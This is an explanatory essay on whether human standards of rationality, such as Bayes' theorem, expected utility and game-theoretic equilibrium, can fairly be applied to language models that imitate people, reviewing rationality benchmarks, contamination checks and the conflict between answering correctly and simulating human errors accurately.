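# Whether Human Standards of Rationality Apply to Language Models That Simulate People

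## What rationality standards are, and what it means for a model to imitate a person

A standard of rationality is a rule for judging how well someone thinks or chooses, based on whether their beliefs agree with one another and with the evidence, or whether their plans serve their aims. Philosophers, psychologists and economists developed these rules for people, but researchers now also apply them to large language models, which are programs that produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Some researchers use the models as substitutes for human subjects. They instruct a model to answer as a person of a certain age and occupation, give it a question from a psychology experiment, and score the reply by the rule written for people, although it is not obvious that the rule applies to a model imitating a person.

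Suppose an experimenter instructs a model to answer as a 45-year-old nurse and gives it a screening problem. *Good fences make for good neighbors but bad science*, a review of research on probabilistic reasoning, presents this problem as typical of its kind. In the problem, 5% of babies have Down's syndrome, and a blood test comes back positive for 80% of affected babies and 20% of unaffected ones. If a pregnant woman tests positive, what is the chance that her baby has Down's syndrome? The model answers 80% in the nurse's voice.

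The right answer is about 17%. Of 1,000 pregnancies, 50 involve Down's syndrome, and 40 of those test positive. Of the other 950, 190 test positive too. So 40 of the 230 positive results are true ones. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the same figure:

P(Down's | positive) = (0.05 × 0.80) / (0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.20) = 0.04 / 0.23 ≈ 0.17

Someone who answers 80% has reported how often the test catches an affected baby but ignored how rare affected babies are. Psychologists call this base-rate neglect, and doctors are prone to it. *Health professionals' and service users' interpretation of screening test results* (Bramwell et al., 2006) found that only 34% of the obstetricians questioned could correctly say what a positive Down's result means. *Base-Rate Error in the Interpretation of Immunohistochemistry* retells a scenario by David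 Eddy, in which a woman with a 1% risk of breast cancer gets a malignant reading from a mammogram that catches 79.2% of cancers and clears 90.4% of healthy patients. Her chance of having cancer is 7.7%. *Analysis of Physicians’ Probability Estimates of a Medical Outcome* (Arkes, Aberegg and Arpin, 2022) reports that 95% of physicians gave a figure about ten times as high.

One reader will call the model's answer of 80% a failure of reasoning. Another will call it a good imitation, since a real nurse might well have said the same, though the figures above come from doctors. A third will say it is neither, because nothing in the model had an opinion about the baby.

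### Belief, choice and how they go wrong

Theoretical rationality covers what to believe and how strongly. The nurse's question about how confident she should be, given the evidence, is therefore a question of theoretical rationality. Philosophers call that degree of confidence a credence and write it as a number from 0 to 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Rationality* (2023) gives a simpler example, in which Ali believes that he is Superman, that Superman can fly, and that he himself cannot fly, so at least one of his beliefs must be false.

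Practical rationality covers what to prefer, intend and do, given one's beliefs and aims. Suppose a nurse prefers day shifts to evenings, evenings to nights, and nights to days. Even if she has every fact about the rota right, her preferences run in a circle, so whichever shift she gets, she would rather have another.

Many failures of rationality involve both beliefs and intentions. For example, a person might intend to go to medical school and believe that she must take the entrance exam to get in, but not intend to take it. Philosophers count this as a practical failure because the fault is in what she intends, but an observer who knew only her intentions could not detect it. The same is true of akrasia, or weakness of will, in which a person believes that, all things considered, she ought to do something but does not intend to do it.

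Beliefs and choices can also be irrational in two different ways. Way (2022), reviewing Alex Worsnip's book *Fitting Things Together*, calls a person substantively rational when she responds correctly to reasons, for instance by believing what her evidence supports, and structurally rational when her attitudes fit together. Coherence norms are standards of structural rationality. We can see that Ali's three beliefs clash without knowing anything about his circumstances. Someone who believes in astrology may be perfectly coherent but can be criticized for relying on bad evidence.

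Coherence alone doesn't make beliefs reasonable. Ali could restore it by concluding that he can fly. On what philosophers call the wide-scope reading, the norm forbids only the combination of beliefs, and the evidence determines which one he should give up. Other philosophers read some of these norms more narrowly, so that holding one attitude requires holding a particular other one.

Surveys of clinicians show how the tests differ in practice. Arkes and colleagues asked physicians to estimate the chance that a two-step event would succeed and the chance of each step. In one scenario, a baby lies brow first during labour and must turn into a deliverable position before being delivered vaginally. The chance that both steps succeed cannot exceed the chance of either one. Across three such surveys, 78.1% of 215 physicians gave estimates that broke this rule, an error psychologists call the conjunction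 fallacy. The researchers could detect it without knowing the true odds because they compared each physician's estimates with one another. *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing* instead compares estimates with the scientific evidence, and reports that primary-care practitioners put the probability of disease 2 to 10 times too high. A practitioner could make errors that large even if their estimates were consistent with one another.

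The nurse's answer of 80% could reflect either fault. If she accepts all the figures in the problem and still says 80%, her credences are inconsistent with each other. If she overlooked the 5%, she failed to use evidence she was given.

### Irrational, arational, or merely working properly

These standards presuppose something that has beliefs, preferences or intentions. In *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) distinguish being irrational from being arational. A person with contradictory beliefs is irrational because she fails to meet standards that apply to her, while a toaster is arational because the standards do not apply to it. A reader who answers "neither" in the nurse case is treating the model as arational.

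Hofweber and colleagues therefore ask first whether a language model has internal states, such as beliefs, that can be assessed for rationality, then whether coherence norms apply to those states, and finally whether the model meets those norms. A bad score on a reasoning test bears only on the last question, and only if the answer to the first two is yes.

*Foundations of Rationality* (Chater, 2025) points out that attributing a belief to something already involves expecting it to behave rationally in light of that belief. Many theorists have argued that we are not justified in attributing mental states to anything without assuming some rationality. If they are right, we cannot first establish that a model has beliefs and only then look for rational patterns in its behaviour, because those patterns would be much of the evidence for the beliefs.

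People also use "rational" without referring to beliefs. An AI system is rational in what Hofweber and colleagues call the deflationary sense if and only if it does what it is supposed to do. They contrast this with a representational sense, in which rationality depends on whether the behaviour arose in the proper way from internal states that represent the world.

The two senses differ in the nurse case. An answer of 80% is a malfunction if a hospital installed the model to advise patients. But if a psychologist set it up to predict what nurses say, and nurses do say 80%, the model is working properly and counts as rational in the thin sense. We can't tell from either result whether anything inside the model amounts to misplaced confidence about a baby.

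### Three yardsticks

To score an answer, a researcher needs a standard to compare it with. Three standards are in common use, and people discussing language models often switch between them without saying so.

The ideal consists of logic, probability theory and, for choices, expected utility theory. Expected utility theory deals with prospects, which are lists of possible outcomes with their probabilities, such as an even chance of losing €10 or winning €20. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* follows John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in stating the theory as three axioms about a person's preferences.

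- **Ordering.** Of any two prospects she prefers one or is indifferent between them, and if she likes P at least as well as Q, and Q at least as well as R, then she likes P at least as well as R.
- **Continuity.** If Q lies between P and R in her ranking, some gamble between P and R is exactly as good to her as Q.
- **Independence.** If she likes P at least as well as Q, she still does after someone mixes each of them with the same third prospect in the same proportion.

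The nurse with circular preferences about shifts breaks the ordering axiom, provided that she holds all three preferences at once; a person who liked nights in March and days in June has only changed her mind. If someone's preferences satisfy all three axioms, then there is a function u, her utility, that assigns a number to each outcome x, and she ranks prospects by

V(P) = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

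where p₁ is the probability of outcome x₁, and so on. If utility is simply money, the gamble above is worth €5, and a version with a two-thirds chance of losing is worth nothing. The axioms leave it open what she values. They constrain the pattern of her preferences, so they are coherence norms for choice.

The average human score is the share of people who get a problem right. A model that interpreted positive Down's syndrome test results correctly half the time would fall short of the ideal but do better than Bramwell's obstetricians. The average also depends on the wording. *Comprehension and computation in Bayesian problem solving* reviews nearly two decades of debate over natural frequencies, which make problems easier for people by stating them in counts (40 of 230) instead of the usual percentages. Calling a model "better than human" on such a problem therefore means little unless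 we know which people it was compared with and which version they saw.

A simulation can also be compared with the whole spread of human answers. In the first of the surveys by Arkes and colleagues, obstetricians who read about the same labour gave estimates of the chance of a successful delivery that ranged from 1% to 93%. Hardly any of them may have given an answer close to the average. Simulating a population means reproducing this variation, including the minority who get the answer right. To match the spread in Bramwell's sample, a group of a hundred simulated obstetricians would need about 34 who interpreted the Down's result correctly and 66 who made the kinds of mistakes that real obstetricians make. A group that was entirely correct would meet the ideal instead, and one that was entirely wrong would agree only with the majority of the sample.

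The ideal is a normative standard, whereas the average and the spread are descriptions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difference with arithmetic. Axioms determine what counts as correct addition, and psychology describes how people actually add. A school curriculum prescribes methods, which differ for children and adults although the axioms are the same for both. The sum of 7 and 5 stays the same however many children get it wrong, and a wrong probability is still wrong if two-thirds of obstetricians give it. So a researcher who praises a model for making human errors and a colleague who faults it for the same errors need not disagree, because they may be using different standards.

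### Loosening the ideal

The ideal is hard even for people to meet. The statistician Leonard Savage pointed out that someone betting on a remote digit of π would have to compute that digit to comply fully with the theory, even if the computation cost more than the prize. Herbert Simon, who introduced the term "bounded rationality", similarly noted that the textbook method for finding the best move in chess would require a player to evaluate more positions than there are molecules in the universe.

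Simon's alternative was satisficing, in which the chooser sets a threshold for what is good enough, goes through the options, and takes one that meets it. Not every theorist accepts adjusting the standard to human limits in this way. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents*, some dismiss those limits as irrelevant to how people ought to reason, while others try to accommodate them in the theory.

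Ecological accounts of rationality also consider the environment in which a decision is made. A bird that picks insects off plants does well where insects sit on plants and badly where they are mostly in the air, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats decision strategies in the same way. In some environments, it can be sensible to ignore information. Tallying, one of the encyclopedia's examples, counts the cues for and against a prediction without weighting them. With small samples, it has predicted new cases better than linear regression, which fits a weight for each cue to the data.

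Limited computing power may excuse some errors. Chater describes proposals that the mind approximates probabilities by drawing samples, and these may systematically explain certain mistakes. But the conjunction fallacy among physicians is hard to attribute to limited computing power. In their third survey, Arkes and colleagues first asked for the chances of the two steps. The doctors often gave round numbers such as 30% or 40%, which are easy to multiply, but 70.3% still committed the fallacy. Across all three surveys, one of 215 physicians gave exactly the product. The researchers concluded that the doctors did not know the multiplication rule or did not see that it applied.

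Bounded standards are also hard to apply to a simulated person, because they depend on the limits of a particular thinker. A nurse with two minutes and no pencil has different limits from a language model, and telling the model to answer as a nurse does not give it the nurse's limits.

### How a language model produces an answer

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. Software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again, building the answer one token at a time. The software can always pick the most likely token or draw one at random in proportion to the probabilities, which engineers call sampling.

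The choice matters for all three yardsticks. Suppose that after the nurse's words "The chance in percent is" the model assigns a probability of 0.6 to "80", 0.2 to "17", and the rest to other numbers. Software that takes the likeliest token prints 80 in every run. With sampling, 80 appears in about sixty runs out of a hundred and 17 in about twenty. The same model therefore gives a single wrong answer under one procedure and a spread of answers under the other. That spread may not resemble the spread among actual nurses, so it has to be compared with data from nurses.

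Developers usually build these systems in stages. They first train a base model only to predict the next token in a large body of text. For that purpose, as Hofweber and colleagues stress, a false sentence that people often write is as good a target as a true one. Developers then train this model further to produce a fine-tuned model, for example on people's ratings of its outputs or on rewards for correct answers. Raters may favour replies that are helpful, concise or truthful. The further training shifts the token probabilities from those that fit the original text towards those that earn a higher reward. Public chat systems are fine-tuned models.

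A persona prompt is a description of a character that the experimenter puts before the question. It changes the text the model continues, not the model's parameters. In a base model, "a 45-year-old nurse" should raise the probability of whatever tends to follow such descriptions in the training text, including common mistakes. Training on correct answers pushes the model towards 17%, whatever the persona. On a question that most real nurses would get wrong, training that brings the model closer to the ideal can therefore make it worse at imitating a nurse.

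## Giving language models the rationality tests made for people

Psychologists and economists measure how rational people are with questionnaires, reasoning tasks and games. A language model can produce an answer to every item in these tests, so many researchers put the same items to models and interpret the scores in the same way. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models*, make the reasoning explicit. Set out as an argument, it runs:

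1. Questionnaires, tasks and games measure how rational a person is.
2. A language model can answer the same items as a participant would.
3. Therefore, the same scores measure how rational the model is.

The conclusion also depends on the premise that whatever connects the score with rationality in people connects them in models. A person's score on a written test about road signs is some evidence of how they will drive, partly because nearly everyone who passes can also see the road. A program with no camera could pass the same test. The premise could hold for only some rationality tests, so researchers have to check it for each one.

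*(Ir)rationality and Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models* (Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi, 2024) defends giving language models rationality tests made for people. Some researchers call for "species-fair" comparisons, in which people and machines each get tests that suit them, because a machine may fail a human test for superficial reasons. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi replied that human tests are right for language models because the models exist to produce human-like language. That is a good reason to compare what models write with what people write, but a weaker reason to think that matching scores have the same cause, and the paper's own results suggest that they often don't.

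Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi counted an agent as rational if it reasons by the rules of logic and probability, and they gave seven models twelve classic tasks, ten times each. GPT-4 did best, with a correct answer and sound reasoning in 69.2% of runs. When the models went wrong, they mostly did not make the mistakes that psychologists had designed the tasks to expose. GPT-3.5 made those mistakes most often, in 21.7% of runs. Other mistakes were less familiar. For example, Google's Bard once worked out which two cards to turn over and then named only one of them. The models also gave different answers to the same question on different runs. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi called this a further kind of irrationality, though sampling tokens at random would produce some of that variation anyway.

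In *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?*, Avena, Bet and Busoni (2026) repeated classic tests on recent commercial models and did not find the biased answers that earlier studies had reported.

### The "Rationality Check!" benchmark

A benchmark is a fixed set of tests for comparing models. Zhou and colleagues assembled theirs from six fields of research and labelled the measures theoretical or practical.

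| Domain | Labelled theoretical | Labelled practical |
|---|---|---|
| Psychology | Self-reflection | Emotion regulation; enjoyment of hard thinking |
| Cognitive science | Analytic or intuitive thinking; logical, causal and scientific reasoning | Critical and open-minded attitudes; biases such as hindsight |
| Decision-making | None | Decision styles; base-rate neglect, conjunction fallacy and other biases |
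| Economics | Overconfidence | Attitudes to risk, loss and delay; sunk costs and other biases |
| Game theory | None | Auctions, guessing games, prisoner's dilemmas, public goods games |
| Collective rationality | None | Cooperation and coordination games; answers reached by groups |

They convert the answers on each measure to a score from 0 to 1 and compare it with a human score from the literature. The comparison group therefore changes from one test to the next, and so does the standard for being "more rational than humans".

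Models did especially well on the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions have a tempting wrong answer. In one, a patch of lily pads doubles in size every day and covers a lake in 48 days, and the participant must say when it covered half the lake. Many people are tempted to say 24 days, but the correct answer is 47. People averaged 0.21 on this test, while OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 1.00. People scored higher than GPT-4o on inductive reasoning (0.64 to 0.50), deductive reasoning (0.84 to 0.69) and causal reasoning (0.82 to 0.52).

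In the game theory domain, copies of the same model played one another. Most models scored below the human average of 0.72. The lowest, a small model called chatglm2-6b, scored 0.36, and only Google's text-bison beat people, with 0.78. In the cooperation and coordination games, almost every model beat people. Zhou and colleagues suggest that this is because models vary less than people and keep to a stable strategy. Stability did not help in the "battle of the sexes", a game in which two players do best by taking turns getting the outcome each prefers, and most models failed to alternate.

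The twenty models in the main comparison date from 2022 to 2024, and most of them, such as Llama 2 and Bard, were already old when the benchmark appeared. An appendix adds reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI's o1 scored 0.93 for inductive and 0.85 for causal reasoning, and DeepSeek's R1 scored 0.87 and 0.98, so people kept their lead only in deduction. On a test for the illusion of control, the tendency to overestimate one's influence over events, people scored 0.59 and both models scored 0 despite the extra reasoning.

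The instructions also conflict with the scoring. The sample prompts tell the model to "act like a participant in this survey", yet Zhou and colleagues score the reasoning tasks for correctness. A model that faithfully imitated an average participant would get about a fifth of the Cognitive Reflection Test right and would look far less rational than GPT-4o, which answered every question correctly and so did not imitate one. Matching human answers is a different aim from answering correctly, so a low score under this prompt could mean either poor reasoning or accurate imitation.

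### Puzzles that models have seen before

Many of these tests are decades old, so a model may have been trained on the questions and their answers, which researchers call contamination. Zhou and colleagues checked for it by lightly rewriting three of the tests. For example, they changed the 48 days in the lake puzzle to 24 and a character's name from John to "Mr. WERITO". GPT-4o scored 0.882 on both versions, and DeepSeek-V2.5 fell from 0.647 to 0.588. The researchers concluded that contamination did not significantly affect the results.

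The check is too weak to support that conclusion. Every reported score is a multiple of one seventeenth, which suggests that each model answered only 17 questions and that DeepSeek's drop amounts to one question. A model that has memorised the trick to the lake puzzle (go back one day) also needs no fresh reasoning when 48 days is changed to 24.

Avena and colleagues disguised their problems more thoroughly by changing the story but keeping the mathematical structure. They tested eight models from 2025 and 2026, including ChatGPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1, each with and without step-by-step reasoning. The models solved nearly all the famous paradoxes in their usual form and did over 20% worse on the disguised versions. They averaged 0.96 on 50 textbook exercises but 0.59 on 20 counterintuitive problems.

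One of the disguised problems reverses the Monty Hall problem. In the original, a contestant picks one of three doors, the host opens another to reveal a goat, and the contestant doubles her chance of winning the car by switching. In the new version, two doors hide sheep and one hides a car, and the contestant wants one particular sheep, which the host cannot tell from the other. The host opens a door she did not choose, picking at random if both hide sheep, and reveals the ordinary one. If her door hides the special sheep, he was certain to reveal the ordinary one. If it hides the car, he had an even chance of doing so, and if it hides the ordinary sheep, he could not have. The chance that she already has the prize is therefore

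P(special sheep | ordinary sheep revealed) = 1 / (1 + ½ + 0) = ⅔

and she should stay where she is. Several models gave the famous advice to switch.

The same thing happens with riddles. Nine models in *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) got 84.9% of genuine riddles right but only 50.7% of look-alikes with no trick, often because they invented a clever reading where the literal one was correct. Models that could complete more of the riddles almost word for word also did better on the genuine ones. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) reports a similar drop between 25 classic puzzles and 149 altered versions. Prompting for structured thinking narrowed the gap but didn't close it.

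These results don't prove that the models can't reason about probability. ChatGPT 5.4 with step-by-step reasoning scored 0.84 on the counterintuitive problems. Avena and colleagues also compared the models' answers with the correct ones, not with those of people, who find such problems hard too. But a model's score on the published wording of a test can overstate how well it will do on a new problem of the same kind.

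Zhou and colleagues considered the games and group tasks safe from contamination because they had written the payoffs and prompts themselves. But one of the group tasks uses multiple-choice questions they did not write, taken from MMLU, a widely used knowledge exam for models. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) reports signs that six leading models had memorised, on average, 72.5% of the MMLU questions sampled.

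### The same bias in different settings

Besides memorisation, the way a model receives evidence can affect its results. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, reduced memorisation by generating 1,000 small fictional worlds, each with its own documents and a question to answer. To test anchoring, the influence of whatever comes first, they let models search for the answer and changed only the order of the first page of results. When a document supporting the wrong answer came first, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 gave that answer 26 percentage points more often, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave it 45.5 points more often. Neither model showed any effect when the researchers supplied all the evidence in full at the start.

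Xiao and Yu acknowledge that the two settings differ in more than the order of the documents, so the comparison does not isolate the cause. Even so, most written bias tests resemble the second setting, so a model could pass one and then do badly at a job in which it has to look for the evidence itself.

A bias in a model can also have the same name as a human bias but little in common with it. Psychologists have attributed the sunk-cost effect, in which people persist with a failing plan, partly to those people's personal responsibility for starting it. Opus 5 persisted more with a failing search strategy after ten steps of failed work than after ten neutral steps. But across the models tested, Xiao and Yu detected no difference in persistence between failed work described as the model's own and the same work described as someone else's. *CogBias* (2026), another benchmark, uses "cognitive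 bias" only for behaviour that resembles human bias and makes no claim about the process behind it.

Tests made to catch human errors may miss errors that people don't make. Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, gave seven models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, 30 management scenarios, each in two versions that differed only in a detail that should not affect the answer. Only one of the six biases tested, anchoring, moved the models in the human direction. Framing, the effect of describing the same option as a gain or as a loss, reliably moved them the opposite way. A scorer who looked only for the human bias might pass such a model, even though its answers depended on the wording. Longer reasoning did not reliably reduce these biases, though with five scenarios per bias the study could easily have missed modest effects.

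### Questionnaires about feelings and habits

The self-report scales are the hardest part of the benchmark to defend. The self-reflection scale asks participants to rate statements such as "I frequently examine my feelings" from 1 to 6. A person's rating is an imperfect report about her life, which a friend or a diary could corroborate. A model's rating might reflect what survey participants usually write, how developers trained the model to describe itself, or something the model regularly does. The rating would measure self-reflection in the model only in the last case, but the prompt tells the model to act like a participant, which calls for the kind of answer participants usually write.

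The emotion-regulation scale is questionable even for people. Zhou and colleagues give a higher rationality score to people who suppress the expression of their emotions more, but a patient who tells her doctor that she is frightened is not making a mistake. A model could suppress emotions only if it had them. The older models in the benchmark scored better on suppression than the advanced ones, and it is unclear what a developer should do about that.

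Researchers can test whether a model's description of itself predicts its behaviour. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) describes a questionnaire based on the behaviour of models instead of people. The answers were reliable and fell into five stable factors, but four of the five predicted neither how people perceived a model's behaviour nor objective measures of it. Wordiness was a partial exception. Many of the 25 models were closely related, which limits the evidence. Survey questions may also bring out a "survey-taking" persona that disappears in other conversations, in which case the questionnaire measured that persona and its results don't show how the model will behave elsewhere.

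The results from "Rationality Check!" support the same conclusion. GPT-4o rated itself below people on the enjoyment of hard thinking but answered every question on the Cognitive Reflection Test correctly. Zhou and colleagues include the enjoyment scale because earlier studies linked it to rational decision-making in people, but GPT-4o's scores don't suggest that the link also holds for the model. All the models described themselves as more rational decision-makers than people do, but most also described themselves as more avoidant, dependent and spontaneous.

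### Errors of belief and attitudes to risk

Some of the labels would be wrong even if only people took the tests. The benchmark's base-rate question describes a study with 995 nurses and 5 doctors. John, a participant chosen at random, lives in a nice house in a fancy neighbourhood and invests a lot of time in his career. Test-takers must judge whether he is more likely to be a nurse or a doctor. The odds start at 199 to 1 in favour of nurse, so the description would have to be more than 199 times as common among doctors as among nurses to make doctor the more likely answer. A wrong answer is an error in belief, since the test-taker has no plan or preference that could be at fault. The conjunction fallacy, which the surveyed physicians committed about childbirth, is also an error in degrees of belief.

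Zhou and colleagues label both as practical because they count avoiding cognitive biases as part of practical rationality. Such errors do lead to bad decisions, but so do errors in deduction, which they label theoretical. Belief bias is the tendency to accept an argument as valid because its conclusion is believable. It is also an error in deduction, yet they label it practical.

The labels matter because Zhou and colleagues also report a strong correlation between models' theoretical and practical scores. If many of the practical tests test beliefs, that correlation is partly between two sets of belief tests. We can't use that part to judge how far models that reason well also choose well.

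Their treatment of risk raises a different problem. On the risk questionnaires, a participant who is less willing to take risks gets a higher rationality score. Expected utility theory contains no such rule, since how cautious a person should be depends on the shape of her own utility function. One item in the benchmark offers an even chance of winning $80 or losing $50, with the option of declining. Suppose a person's utilities are 8 for winning $80, 0 for no change and −10 for losing $50. The gamble is worth

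V = ½(8) + ½(−10) = −1

to her, so she should decline it. Someone who values money in proportion to its amount should accept, since the average result is a gain of $15. Both can satisfy all the axioms.

Zhou and colleagues treat declining the bet as loss aversion and therefore as less rational. To get top marks on both the questionnaires and the bet, a participant would have to say that she avoids risk and then take the bet. Neither caution nor boldness is irrational by itself, though an attitude to risk can be part of an irrational pattern, for instance if it changes whenever someone rewords the same gamble.

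### Defection and cooperation in games

In the benchmark's prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. They get 40 points each if both cooperate and 25 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 50 and the other gets 12. Zhou and colleagues count defection as rational when the players play once or for a known number of rounds, but reward cooperation when the game repeats without end.

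This is less arbitrary than it looks. In a single round, defecting pays more whatever the other player does, so mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only pair of choices from which neither player could gain by changing alone. In a game of ten rounds the same reasoning applies to the last round. Since nothing the players do in round nine can then affect round ten, it applies to round nine as well, and so on back to the first. An endless game has no last round to reason back from. Suppose that the other player cooperates until I defect and defects for ever afterwards. If each round counts δ times as much as the one before, I do at least as well by cooperating when

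40 / (1 − δ) ≥ 50 + 25δ / (1 − δ)

that is, when δ is at least 0.4. But defecting in every round is also an equilibrium of the endless game. To favour cooperation, Zhou and colleagues bring in efficiency, which depends on how high the payoffs are compared with the best and worst possible. So they judge players in one domain by whether each makes the best reply to the other, and in the next by whether they reach a good outcome together.

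The games' prompts give the model the goal of maximising its own earnings, so the games test practical rationality better than many of the questionnaires do. Cooperating in a single-round game is a mistake for a player with that goal, but without it, a player who cares about the other's payoff may cooperate rationally.

The choice of standard makes a large difference for newer models. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models on 38 games. The models behaved like one another in competitive and coordination games, but their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. People cooperate about 37% of the time in one-shot prisoner's dilemmas. In the last of ten rounds, when the other player can no longer retaliate, Opus 4.6 still cooperated 56.9% of the time, while Gemini 3 Pro, which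 had mostly cooperated until then, never did. If we score by defection, GPT-5 Nano is close to perfect and Opus 4.6 does worse than people, but scoring by joint payoffs would tend to reverse the order. The figures for the most advanced models are rough, because those models played only scripted opponents and only once in each set-up.

*Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) reviews fifteen comparisons of language models with people in strategic games and describes the models as mostly fairer, more cooperative or closer to equilibrium. This pattern does not show whether models play more rationally than people, because in a prisoner's dilemma played only once, being more cooperative means being further from equilibrium.

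### What comparable scores are good for

Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that safety training may stop a model from answering some questions, that people get tired and models don't, and that people may manipulate their answers. They also list contamination and the limited selection of models as limits. Apart from contamination, these are mostly worries about whether the comparison is fair, and they rest on the assumption that a test measures the same thing in people and models.

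The best defence of the practice drops that assumption. Zhou and colleagues want developers to see where a model needs improvement and users to judge whether it suits a task, and neither purpose requires a theory of its mind. A hospital choosing a model to interpret screening results needs it to be rational only in the deflationary sense that Hofweber and colleagues describe. In Affonso's results, for example, the cooperation rate fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 6.3% for the later GPT-5 Mini, and a company that used the older model to negotiate with suppliers would want to know that before upgrading.

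But the defence holds only for tests that predict how the model will do the job. A base-rate problem in new wording might predict this, and so might a game that states the player's goal. Nobody has shown what a score for suppressing emotions predicts in a model, so being comparable doesn't make that score useful. An overall average that includes it is harder to use than the separate results, so Kraishan recommends auditing models one bias at a time.

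*Long-term Measurements* (2026) goes further and argues for treating the model as an intervention and measuring its effects on people, rather than treating it as a human-like psychological subject. The hospital could then give its doctors screening problems, with and without the model's help, and compare their estimates.

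## Imitating people accurately versus answering rationally

A model can imitate people well by giving wrong answers. A benchmark like Zhou and colleagues', which tells a model to act like a participant and then marks it for correctness, therefore mixes two standards. These standards can give very different results. Suppose that 70% of people give the tempting wrong answer to a puzzle and 30% give the right one. Three models each answer it many times in the role of an ordinary participant. One is always right, one is wrong in 70% of its runs, and one is always wrong.

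Correctness is just the share of right answers. Fidelity, or how closely a model's answers match those of the people it simulates, needs another measure. A common one is total variation distance, which adds up the gaps between the model's share and the human share for every possible answer and halves the total. It runs from 0, when the shares are identical, to 1, when the model and the people have no answer in common. For the model that is always right, the distance is

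½ (|1 − 0.3| + |0 − 0.7|) = 0.7

| Model | Correct answers | Distance from people |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 100% | 0.7 |
| Wrong in 70% of runs | 30% | 0 |
| Always wrong | 0% | 0.3 |

The model that is always right ranks first for correctness but last for fidelity to human answers, below even the model that never solves the puzzle. Its distance from human answers equals the share of people who make a mistake, so if everyone solved the puzzle, it would score best by both standards.

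Researchers often use neither measure and instead count how often a simulation matches a particular person's answer. *Rethinking the Evaluation and Optimization of LLM-Based Social Simulation* (2026) criticises this practice and points out that existing datasets typically record only one response for each situation. In the invented example, the model that is always wrong matches a randomly chosen person 70% of the time, while the model with exactly the right spread of answers matches only 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time. Matching individuals is a sensible goal for a shop guessing one customer's next purchase, but a bad one for simulating a population, because it favours a model that leaves out the 30% who solve the puzzle.

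### Three questions about one answer

Suppose a model plays a participant called Ann, who says that the lily pads covered half the lake after 24 days. We can ask whether Ann was rational, whether the simulation was accurate, and whether the system used a good method to produce it, and the answers can differ.

Ann made a mistake, since the right answer is 47 days. The simulation may still be accurate, because many people are tempted to answer 24, but we would need to compare many runs with many people's answers to find out. The system might have learned from its training text how people tend to go wrong on such puzzles, or it might have made an arithmetic error and reached 24 by chance. Ann's answer would be the same either way, but only the first process is likely to give a human-like answer to the next puzzle.

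A novelist can write a foolish character convincingly without being foolish, but has made a mistake as a writer if the character keeps saying clever things. A simulator that always answers 47 makes the same kind of mistake, because it makes Ann rational but misrepresents the population. Solving the puzzle afresh each time is therefore a poor method for simulating people, however good it would be for a tutor.

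### Simulated economic agents

*Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (Horton, Filippas and Manning, 2026) makes the best-known case for using models as stand-ins for people. Economists have long reasoned about *Homo economicus*, an imaginary person who chooses rationally. They give him some money, information and preferences, and work out what he would do. Horton and colleagues propose doing the same with a language model, which they call *Homo silicus*. They argue that models suit this purpose because developers train them to respond much as a person would, and because the training text includes most published social science and many discussions of what to buy and how to bargain.

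Horton and colleagues based one of their five experiments on a 1986 survey question, in which a hardware shop raises the price of snow shovels from $15 to $20 the morning after a snowstorm. About 82% of the people surveyed called this unfair or very unfair. The researchers gave GPT-4 six political personas, from socialist to libertarian, and four new prices, from $16 to $100, and collected 100 answers for each combination. Left-leaning personas objected more than right-leaning ones, and larger increases drew more objections.

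The direction of these effects is plausible, but how little the answers vary is much less so. In about half of the 24 combinations, all 100 answers were the same, which would be surprising in a hundred real socialists or conservatives. The left-leaning personas condemned the original increase every time. Nobody knows the politics of the original respondents, Canadians from Toronto and Vancouver, but even if all of them had been on the left, the simulation would have predicted 100% disapproval instead of the observed 82%, a distance of at least 0.18.

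Horton and colleagues also worried that GPT-4 had memorised the shovel study. They translated the question into ten languages, replaced the shovels with goods such as bread and sunscreen, and had GPT-4 write versions intended to change the answer. The effects persisted, which makes it less likely that GPT-4 was simply recalling that study. The argument for *Homo silicus* doesn't depend on the model being ignorant of politics in general.

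In another experiment, the model decided how to divide money with someone who had no say. It chose equal splits when told to care only about equality and selfish ones when told to care only about itself. This shows that a model can act out a preference that a researcher supplies, as *Homo economicus* does in theory, but not which preferences people have. With no preference supplied, some models chose the largest total and others tended to be selfish, so the result would depend on the choice of model. In a test of status quo bias, the tendency to prefer whatever is presented as the current arrangement, some models showed a strong bias and others barely any.

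Horton and colleagues recommend simulations mainly for piloting experiments and exploring ideas cheaply, and say that results about real people still need to be confirmed with human subjects. They disclose a financial interest in the company that hosts their code.

### Choosing gambles too well

Gambles give a sharper test because researchers have both a rational benchmark and a lot of human data. *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025) used 9,831 problems, in each of which at least 15 people had chosen between two gambles. The researchers asked five models from 2024 to predict what a participant would choose. Four of the five also predicted what proportion of people would choose each option, and made the choice themselves as a participant would.

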